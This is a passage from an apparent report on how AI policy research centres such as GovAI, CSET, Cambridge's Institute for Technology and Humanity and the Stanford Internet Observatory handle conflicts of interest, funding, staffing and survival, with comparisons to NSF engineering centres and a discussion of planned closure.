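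Disclosure is the usual remedy, but it often fails in AI policy too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes an article by 17 authors that called for AI policy to follow the evidence. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. A legislator would not have learned from the article that some of its authors ran businesses that the policies might affect.

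A group at MIT was much more open in November 2026. *Unmitigated?* (2026), its study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, discloses that some of the companies in the sample help fund the group. According to the funding statement, those companies had no influence on the study's design, data or conclusions. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study directly, reviewed the design. The statement says that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data, but not whether its review changed the design. With these disclosures, readers can at least check whether the study left out an awkward question.

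Centers that want to avoid company money have few large alternatives, because many of the biggest private donors made their fortunes in technology. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes AI founders and investors spending billions on the technology's social effects. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave $14 million toward a $60 million trial of unconditional cash payments, which he had promoted as a response to AI's effects on jobs. The researchers reported that cash helped people but did not solve deeper problems such as chronic illness, so a donor with a stake in a study's result does not always get a favorable one.

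### GovAI's rules on conflicts of interest

When GovAI announced in 2021 that Allan Dafoe would help lead it while working at DeepMind, a reader objected in the comments and asked how his job there would affect what GovAI studied. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose share price could depend on AI regulation, which was part of GovAI's research agenda.

GovAI replied that it would keep studying regulation, and that in most of its policy work it had been cautious and had seldom called for more or less regulation. This did not fully answer the objection, because a company that fears regulation might be content with a research group that rarely calls for any. GovAI also promised that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from related decisions, such as those about a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behave.

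GovAI later adopted stricter rules. Its *Conflict of Interest* policy bars anyone with a moderate or strong conflict from taking part in the decision, and anyone with a strong one from even offering an opinion. GovAI does not currently accept donations from for-profit organizations. Ben Garfinkel, the director, has the final say on most matters, while Dafoe, now a head of strategy and governance at DeepMind, chairs the board of advisers.

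Part of the policy is out of date. It describes GovAI as a project under the legal authority of Effective Ventures, but GovAI is now an American nonprofit with a British subsidiary, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated in July. The policy also describes a board with members from industry, among other fields, while a newer description on GovAI's website mentions only academia, philanthropy and the policy community. GovAI lists five directors, none of whom works for an AI company, and Dafoe is not among them. GovAI seems to have dealt with the original conflict mostly by moving Dafoe out of authority, and its posted rules may not describe how it handles conflicts now.

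CSET accepts money from companies but monitors its staff for conflicts of interest. Its funding policy requires employees to tell their managers about outside jobs, relationships and financial interests that overlap with their work. CSET keeps the disclosures in a register, which it reviews regularly and whenever a project starts, and it may take someone off a project or add a note to the report. The register is internal, so outsiders can't check it. The policy also doesn't limit how much of the budget may come from one donor.

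Because GovAI refused company money, it had to raise its budget from a small group of foundations, and about 80% of its early income came from one foundation whose main donor owned part of Anthropic. CSET accepted money from Google, so it has at least one large donor outside that group. A center that reduces its dependence on companies may become more dependent on a single foundation, and vice versa.

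Withdrawing from a decision works best when the decision is small and easy to identify. A DeepMind employee can stay out of a ranking that includes DeepMind more easily than a discussion about whether to study company liability next year, because almost every item on the agenda affects DeepMind somehow. Henry Shevlin's jobs at Cambridge and Google DeepMind present a similar difficulty, since machine consciousness, Shevlin's specialty, matters to both.

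Disclosure rules of this kind don't cover the jobs researchers hope to get. A researcher with a year left on her contract may be wondering whether Anthropic will hire her, but she has nothing to enter in a register. She might soften a paragraph about the company without noticing.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The clearest dispute about outside pressure on a university center involves the Stanford Internet Observatory, which Stanford University set up in 2019 to study the misuse of social media, including child exploitation and false claims about elections and vaccines. During the 2020 and 2022 elections, it ran a project with the University of Washington that tracked false and misleading claims about voting.

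Republicans in Congress and conservative activists said this work amounted to censorship. Representative Jim Jordan's subcommittee demanded documents, including some from students, and three lawsuits accused the observatory's researchers of colluding with the government to suppress speech. The researchers denied it. In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the observatory's research manager. Another team member's contract had expired, and others on the team of eight had been told to look for work elsewhere. The founding director, Alex Stamos, had stepped down in November 2023, for what Stanford said were personal reasons.

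There are two accounts of why the Stanford observatory collapsed. According to Platformer, the university had decided that the observatory was more trouble than it was worth. Jordan evidently thought that the campaign had worked, and wrote "Free speech wins again!" on X. *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the collapse a victory for right-wing extremists. It quoted The Washington Post, whose source said that two lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees.

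Stanford University said in its *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)* that it "has not shut down or dismantled SIO as a result of outside pressure", but that the founding grants would "soon be exhausted". Remaining staff would continue existing projects under faculty leadership. According to Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks*, Stamos and DiResta thanked Stanford for defending their work in court and said they hoped the university would support the rest of the team.

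Both accounts can be true, because the political pressure may have caused the shortage of money. A foundation considering a grant to the observatory in early 2024 would have known that Congress might demand its emails and that the researchers would spend much of their time with lawyers. It could have supported a less controversial project elsewhere. If several foundations reasoned this way, the grants would have run out as Stanford said, but Jordan's campaign would have been the cause. Michigan Public, citing the Post, reported that the observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate.

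Soft money also allows a university to let staff go without giving a reason. If the eight people had been permanent employees, Stanford would have had to dismiss them in the middle of a congressional inquiry and give reasons they could contest. Because they were on contracts, it only had to let the contracts run out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the university gave in, ran out of money or was relieved that a grant was ending.

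Platformer reported that the child safety work, a journal and an annual conference would continue, while research on elections, which Republicans had attacked most, would end. This looks like a response to pressure, but money explains at least part of it, because the journal had its own grant from the Omidyar Network. Stanford also said that its faculty and staff would keep studying misinformation around the 2024 election, though as a question of psychology and media.

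The legal bill, like the choice of projects, suggests that pressure influenced Stanford's decision. If each of the eight team members cost $250,000 a year, including overhead, the team cost $2 million a year, which is probably no more than Stanford spent on lawyers. The university could have afforded to keep the observatory. But it presumably had to defend itself in the lawsuits, and few universities pay for a research group indefinitely after its grants end. Pressure very likely made the observatory harder to fund and less attractive to keep, but nobody has shown that Stanford ended contracts to satisfy Congress.

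One of the lawsuits, Hines v. Stamos, outlasted the observatory. Activists filed it in May 2023, and America First Legal's *U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory* reports that the judge refused to dismiss it and would let the plaintiffs demand evidence. The same court dismissed the case more than three years after the filing, according to Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*. By then many of the researchers had cut back their work or changed jobs. DiResta celebrated the win in July 2026, two years after leaving Stanford.

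### Would permanent posts have protected the work?

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with the Stanford group. It worked on the same election project, and its co-founder, Kate Starbird, was a defendant in the same lawsuit (DiResta, *Happy July 4 We Beat Stephen Miller in Court*). It also began with a large grant, $5 million from the Knight Foundation, according to the University of Washington. But it kept going, and in 2024 it announced that it would publish rapid research on rumors about that year's election, the kind of work the Stanford group was giving up.

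Starbird has tenure, so the university could not end her research by letting a contract expire. She and other permanent faculty could also decide for themselves to keep studying elections. At Stanford, Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication who already ran a separate laboratory, took over the observatory's remaining work. The work that continued there was largely work that a permanent professor was willing to lead.

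Stanford and Washington differed in more than tenure. Washington is a public university, and its center may have had more money left. Tenure also protects only the person who holds it, and InvestigateWest's *The University of Washington is trying to weather a storm of setbacks* shows that even the surviving center was struggling. If everyone on the Stanford team had held a permanent post, the lawsuits would still have taken up their time and driven away their funders, but the team could have waited for the court to rule and then started again.

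Academic freedom, the principle that scholars may pursue and publish their ideas without punishment from their university, protects people on short contracts much less in practice than on paper. The US Supreme Court set out the law for public universities in two 1972 cases. In *Board of Regents v. Roth*, it held that a state university in Wisconsin owed an assistant professor hired for one year neither reasons nor a hearing when it declined to rehire him, because his contract gave him no claim to a further one-year appointment. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, it held that a state college may not refuse to renew a teacher's contract as punishment for protected speech, even if the teacher has no tenure.

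A researcher on a fixed-term contract at a public university has a right not to lose her job for her opinions, but the university usually does not have to tell her why she lost it. Stanford is private, so the constitutional protection of free speech does not bind it, and its staff have to rely on their contracts and the university's policies. American universities write such policies mainly for faculty, and many people at policy centers are not faculty.

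In England, the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 requires universities to protect academic staff from losing their jobs or chances of promotion for expressing controversial or unpopular opinions within the law, and it makes no exception for people on fixed-term contracts. But it does not oblige a university to pay for a project after the grant ends, and a tribunal has accepted that Oxford may match its contracts to outside funding. A researcher whose contract and grant end on the same day would have to show that the university would have kept her if she had written something else, and she would rarely have the documents to prove it. Oxford's hiring freeze also emptied the Future of Humanity Institute without anyone having to object to its papers.

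## Which arrangements have kept centers going?

There are too few AI policy centers to calculate a meaningful survival rate, and the best figures come from engineering centers. Since 1985 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded Engineering Research Centers, university units in which several departments work with companies on a technology such as power electronics or engineered tissue. The NSF supports each center for about ten years, reduces its payments during the last two, and expects it to continue afterward with other money.

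### How many engineering centers survived?

In *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, a study commissioned by the NSF, Williams and Lewis (2010) found that 27 of the 33 centers that had completed their NSF funding (82%) still existed. By June 2025, 57 centers had completed their funding, and about 44 of them (77%) were still going, according to the ERC Association's *Status of ERCs by Year*.

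Both rates leave out centers that the NSF dropped early. The NSF reviewed each center in its third and sixth years, and eight of the 64 centers that operated between 1985 and 2014 failed a review, according to *Chapter 9* of the ERC Association's history of the program. Counting those eight as failures lowers the 2025 survival rate to about 68% (44 of 65). The rate would be lower if the NSF has dropped others since 2014.

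More than 70% of the surviving centers had less money than during their NSF years. Their annual budgets ranged from $0.3 million to $50 million, with a median of about $2 million, roughly half of what the NSF alone had paid in a center's best years. Two centers were down to one or two professors. Judged by staff, budget and program, then, fewer than 82% of the centers had lasted.

Most of the surviving centers kept their original mix of research, teaching and work with companies, and 23 of the 27 still had all the features that Williams and Lewis considered essential. Four had grown into something larger, such as a consortium or an institute. One of these had created a new academic department with its own undergraduate major, which made it hard to separate the center's achievements from the department's.

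Two-thirds of the surviving centers said that losing NSF funding had harmed teamwork and collaboration between departments. The NSF's money had been fairly flexible, so centers had used it for things that other funders rarely paid for, such as long-term research and administrators. After it ended, directors spent more time raising money, and most centers did more short-term, applied research.

### What the survivors had in common

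University support mattered a great deal. Most of the successful centers received between $50,000 and $1 million a year from their universities after NSF support ended. Some universities let centers keep part of the overhead on their grants, while others gave them space, equipment or money for students. Universities also contributed to some closures. The reasons disbanded centers gave included a university that wanted fewer centers and another that broke a promise to share royalties.

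The successful centers also tended to have a core of professors who still wanted to work together when there was less money, and courses that the university valued enough to keep. Most had involved professors, companies and university administrators in planning for the end of the grant.

More than a third of the surviving centers didn't start this planning until the last two or three years of NSF funding. The ERC Association's *Section 4.7* advises centers to begin by the third year and to have a business plan by the fifth. Starting that early makes sense because it takes time to persuade a university to pay for anything permanent, and in the worked budget for a £10 million grant the director has to apply for new money by the end of year seven.

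Changing direction seems to have been risky. Of the ten centers that did best, eight had planned to continue much as they were, compared with three of the eight that struggled most. But a center whose industry is collapsing may have to try something new, so the trouble could have led to the change of plan rather than resulted from it. Williams and Lewis warn that their judgments about success are qualitative and that they had less information about the centers that did badly.

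The evidence on company funding is mixed. A 2000 study of the same program by the research firm SRI International suggested that strong industry support could make it harder for a center to survive in its original form, because companies rarely paid for long-term research or teaching. Williams and Lewis found that industry support was associated with survival. Both findings can be right, since a center that depends on company contracts can stay open but do different work.

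Companies could also be useful allies. One director resigned and closed the center when its NSF funding ended. The companies on its advisory board asked the university to find a new director and revive it, and by 2010 it was healthy again. FHI's attempt to have its main funder speak to Oxford's vice-chancellor went much worse, according to its staff, but FHI wanted more autonomy from a faculty, which is harder for a university to grant than a new director.

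### Are engineering centers a fair comparison?

AI policy centers have some of the same problems. They cross departments, and many start with one large grant that ends on a set date. Their chances of surviving are probably lower than the American survival rates.

The biggest difference between the surviving engineering centers and FHI is their staff. The engineering centers had an average of 26 professors and 17 research staff. An engineering professor normally has a post in a department, which keeps paying the salary when a center's grant ends. The center can then shrink to two professors and keep its name until funding returns. FHI's researchers mostly had short contracts, so when Oxford stopped the institute from hiring, it had no lasting core of staff to keep it open.

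Engineering centers also had more varied income. In 2009, the 21 centers the NSF was funding got 41% of their money from it, 28% from other federal agencies, 12% from universities and 11% from companies. CSET got most of its known income from one foundation. An engineering center can charge companies to use its test equipment or earn royalties from a patent, while a policy center has little to sell. A policy center that takes money from the companies whose products it studies also has a conflict of interest, which is mostly not a concern for a power electronics center.

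Policy centers do have two advantages, since they need no laboratories and many students want to study AI policy. The features most likely to carry over from engineering are therefore partial university funding, permanent professors, and courses. Cambridge has gone furthest in trying to provide them.

### Cambridge's three centers

In November 2023 Cambridge put three centers into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity: CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), which develops AI systems as well as studying them. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of the university's large divisions, according to the university's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. The institute called itself an "umbrella structure" under which the centers would continue their own work.

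This arrangement puts the centers directly under a School, with no philosophy faculty in between. The institute has its own manager, who handles recruitment and budgets and reports to a School administrator. The institute spends about £6 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026).

CFI's Leverhulme grant averaged £1 million a year, which CFI shared with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. If the grant had ended in October 2026 with nothing to replace it, CFI's parent institute would have lost at most about a sixth of its spending, and CFI itself would have lost a much larger share.

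Cambridge does not appear to have announced a single grant to replace it. Cambridge's fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, invites donors and companies to become partners. The university's list of outside grants in the humanities and social sciences, *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, includes projects at CSER and CHIA but none at CFI. CFI's absence is weak evidence, because the list is only a sample and researchers have to ask for missing grants to be added.

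Teaching has clearly grown. CFI's first master's course, in AI ethics and society, is part-time and was going into its fourth year when the institute opened. The course's students included lawyers, health service staff and senior people from technology companies. CFI teaches it with the university's continuing education department, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*. In 2023 CFI added a full-time master's degree, an MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. It also has a doctoral program in AI and society. CSER announced plans to admit the first students to its own MPhil, in global risk and resilience, in October 2025, and CHIA planned its first intake for the same month.

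Emmert wrote that centers rarely control degrees or tenure, the two things universities value most. The Cambridge centers now offer degrees, and some of their staff have permanent jobs. Student fees bring in money every year without a grant renewal, but a master's course has to attract new students each autumn. Overseas enrolment on such courses has already fallen sharply, and a new course with few applicants can close before a ten-year grant would run out.

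### How many of the posts are permanent?

The institute's advertisements show a mixture of contracts. A dash means that the date is unknown.

| Deadline for applications | Center | Post | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | CHIA | Two assistant professors, to lead new degrees | Fixed-term |
| September 2024 | CFI | Assistant teaching professor | 12 months at first |
| February 2025 | CFI | Assistant professor, social science of AI | Permanent |
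| February 2025 | CFI | Assistant professor, AI and ethical design | Permanent |
| — | CFI | Assistant professor, policy or law of AI | Fixed-term |
| February 2026 | CSER | Assistant professor, global risk and resilience | Three years at first |
| July 2026 | Whole institute | Institute manager | Permanent |

In 2025 the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members, two at each center, all of whom would teach that year. The two at CFI, Lucius Caviola and Dorian Peters, probably got permanent posts, since their titles match the permanent jobs listed in the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024) and *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*. The two at CHIA, Ariel Goldstein and Umang Bhatt, probably got the fixed-term posts listed in the university's *Assistant Professor (CHIA) x 2 (Fixed Term)* (2024). The contracts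 of the two at CSER, Charlotte Hammer and Alexandru Marcoci, are not public, so their posts could be either permanent or fixed-term.

Peters was already an associate director at CFI in 2023, so at least one of the permanent jobs went to an existing staff member. Moves like this were very hard to arrange at FHI.

CFI could offer permanent posts when the others could not, probably because its degrees were older. By the time CFI advertised its two permanent jobs, it had run a master's course for several years. CSER's degree was about two months old when it advertised a post for which the University of Cambridge had three years of funding, and a cautious School would want to see whether students kept applying. The age of the degrees doesn't explain everything, because CFI has also advertised short contracts for teachers. One was the job in the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (CFI)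 (Fixed Term)*. Another, in policy or law, was meant to help with CFI's "expanding teaching programme", according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in the policy or law of AI, data and algorithms*.

The number of permanent posts is unknown. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page lists 27 academic staff by title, including teaching fellows and assistant research professors, but titles do not show when contracts end. Some senior staff also hold posts elsewhere in the university. Anna Korhonen, who runs CHIA and co-directs the institute, is a professor in the languages faculty. If CHIA closed, she would presumably still have a job there, like the professors at the American engineering centers.

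CSER and CFI have also changed leaders without closing. The historian Matthew Connelly came from Columbia University in 2023 to direct CSER, and by 2026 Sonja Amadae was its director. GPI, by contrast, closed within a year of its director's resignation. A center with students has to find someone to run the course, whatever happens to its research program.

### What does teaching cost in research time?

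CFI's full-time master's degree gives a rough idea of how much staff time a degree takes. The University of Cambridge promises each student ten hours of individual supervision. Staff teach 60 hours of classes a year, made up of a 12-hour core module and eight six-hour electives. Students also present their own work in about 24 hours of seminars. Each student writes two essays and a dissertation, totaling up to 24,000 words, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*.

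Most of the work happens outside the classroom. Suppose each hour of class takes three hours to prepare, and each hour of supervision takes another hour of reading drafts. Suppose also that two examiners each need six hours to mark a student's work, and that one member of staff attends the student seminars. The course then takes 264 hours a year plus 32 hours for each student.

Suppose a full-time academic works 1,650 hours a year and costs £70,000, as in the worked budget, and the center keeps £7,000 of each student's fee after the university takes its share. These sums are invented because the division of fees at Cambridge is not public.

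| Students | Staff hours | Posts needed for teaching | Posts the fees pay for | Posts left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 584 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 1,064 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 1,864 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

On these assumptions, a course with 25 students pays for almost two researchers after covering its own teaching. But if the center kept only about £1,800 of each student's fees, the course would just cover its teaching, and the center's staff would gain no research time. The calculation leaves out admissions, scholarships, administrators and the work of designing a course, which is heaviest in the first years.

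If six people share the 1,064 hours of teaching equally, each spends about 11% of the year on it. If two people do it all, each spends almost a third, and they may well be the senior people the center needs to write grant applications. CSER's degree takes somewhat more teaching. Cambridge gives its students 24 hours of core classes, electives of six hours each, an eight-hour practical module and the same ten hours of supervision.

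Some of this teaching helps research. Cambridge can change its electives each year to match what staff are studying, so a researcher writing about AI liability can teach a class on it. Teaching also helps in the REF, whose staff count excludes many junior researchers on grants. When a center turns a research post into a teaching one, its university may therefore earn both fees and additional core funding from the same person.

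Teaching programs limit a center's freedom to change subject. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) moved from human enhancement to AI in a few years, partly because nobody had enrolled to study enhancement. A center with four electives on AI ethics and 25 paying students will find it harder to switch to a more neglected topic.

### Three other designs

Other AI policy groups have found different answers to the same problems.

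| Group | Money | Posts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Technology and Humanity, Cambridge | Fees, grants and gifts | A mixture of permanent and fixed-term | A School of the university |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | A large gift from one donor | Within a faculty | Faculty of Philosophy |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Program funding, probably for a set period | Probably fixed-term, apart from professors with posts elsewhere | A cross-university school |
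| GovAI | Grants from foundations | Contracts of one or two years | Its own board |

A large gift can solve the problem of soft money if the university invests it. Suppose a center receives a £10 million endowment and can spend 4% of it each year without reducing its real value. That is £400,000 a year, enough for four posts at the worked budget's full cost of £100,000 each. The same £10 million as a ten-year grant pays for eight posts, but the endowed center can offer its four researchers permanent jobs and never has to apply for the money again. It is not clear how much of Stephen Schwarzman's gift to Oxford is endowment.

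A gift does not protect a center from its host faculty. The Institute for Ethics in AI belongs to the same faculty that stopped FHI from hiring. It is probably safer there, because much of its subject is moral philosophy, which the faculty would teach anyway and in which it can judge candidates. Relying on this fit also limits what the institute can do. If it wanted to hire engineers to inspect AI models, it could have the same trouble FHI had appointing senior people from other disciplines.

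A program in a cross-university school is better suited to mixing disciplines, since no single department owns the school. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, which paid for the first years of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The school let FHI change its subject but did not make it permanent, and FHI's staff still worked for the philosophy faculty. If the Initiative works on similar terms, it is a good place to start a line of research but not to spend a career, except for professors who already have permanent posts in a department.

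GovAI, the nonprofit that left Oxford in 2021, has moved furthest from a host university's control. It can hire whom it likes, but it depends on foundation grants and has no university to support it. If its main funders withdrew, it would have to close within a year or two unless it had large reserves.

An endowment protects a center from its funders' decisions but not from its host university's, and independent nonprofit status does the reverse. Cambridge's approach offers some protection against both, because fees do not depend on a foundation and a university is reluctant to close a course with students on it. However, it requires the staff to teach. For a center that wants to keep a team together for twenty years, this looks like the best of the four designs, though the evidence is thin. None of them has existed in its present form for ten years, the time the NSF gives an engineering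 center.

### Should a center plan to close?

All this assumes that a center should last. Sandberg relayed a suggestion to close every organization after 20 years. It may have been partly a consolation, since FHI had lasted 19, but there is a serious argument for it.

Centers can finish their work. One of the disbanded engineering centers told Williams and Lewis that it saw no need to survive because the first centers had already changed how American universities taught engineering and helped the industries that the NSF wanted to help. It added that many of those industries had matured and that it was naive to expect companies to take over the funding.

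Staying open can also spoil what made a center worth having. The engineering centers that carried on spent more time on fundraising and did more short-term work for companies. FHI wrote reports for an insurer when money was short. A center that is set to close in year ten and has enough money until then has no reason to take work it does not care about.

Planned closure would also free money for new groups. Foundations that support AI policy have limited budgets, and a fixed end date makes them consider whether the next £10 million should go to the same people. The NSF adopted its time limit for much the same reason. The White House budget office asked for a limit in 1986, and the NSF's governing board later set it at ten years for all the agency's major centers.

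The main objection to a fixed end date is that it is arbitrary. Most of the engineering centers said this of the ten-year limit, and 75% thought the NSF had been too optimistic about their ability to support themselves. Some fields mature in less than a decade, while others, clearly including AI policy in 2026, are still changing quickly after two. Closing a center in 2024 because it had opened in 2004 would have been odd, since governments had just begun to ask for its advice.

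An end date also encourages staff to leave early, as in the worked budget, because they can't even hope for a new grant that might have kept them.

Starting again is also hard. The NSF allowed engineering centers to compete for a second award if they proposed a substantially new vision. Nine tried and three succeeded, all from the first group of centers, and only one completed a full second term. About half of the centers that failed thought the attempt had lost them industry support, and more than a third thought it had hurt their reputation.

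How a center closes matters at least as much as when. When two of the first six engineering centers failed their third-year reviews, the NSF reduced their funding by a third in each of the next two years so that students would not lose support suddenly. FHI's staff, by contrast, spent more than three years under a hiring freeze with no stated end or purpose.

Renewable terms, like the five-year terms of the University of California's multi-campus research units, are a middle course between permanence and a fixed end. They let a university close a center that has run out of ideas without closing the others. They work best when staff have somewhere to go afterwards, for instance because a department holds their permanent posts.

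Cambridge's design makes planned closure harder. The university would have to teach the remaining students, find work for the permanent staff and give up the fees. That protects CFI if a foundation loses interest or a head of School dislikes its politics. It would also protect CFI if its research became dull, so the School would need another way to notice that, such as a regular review by people from outside Cambridge.
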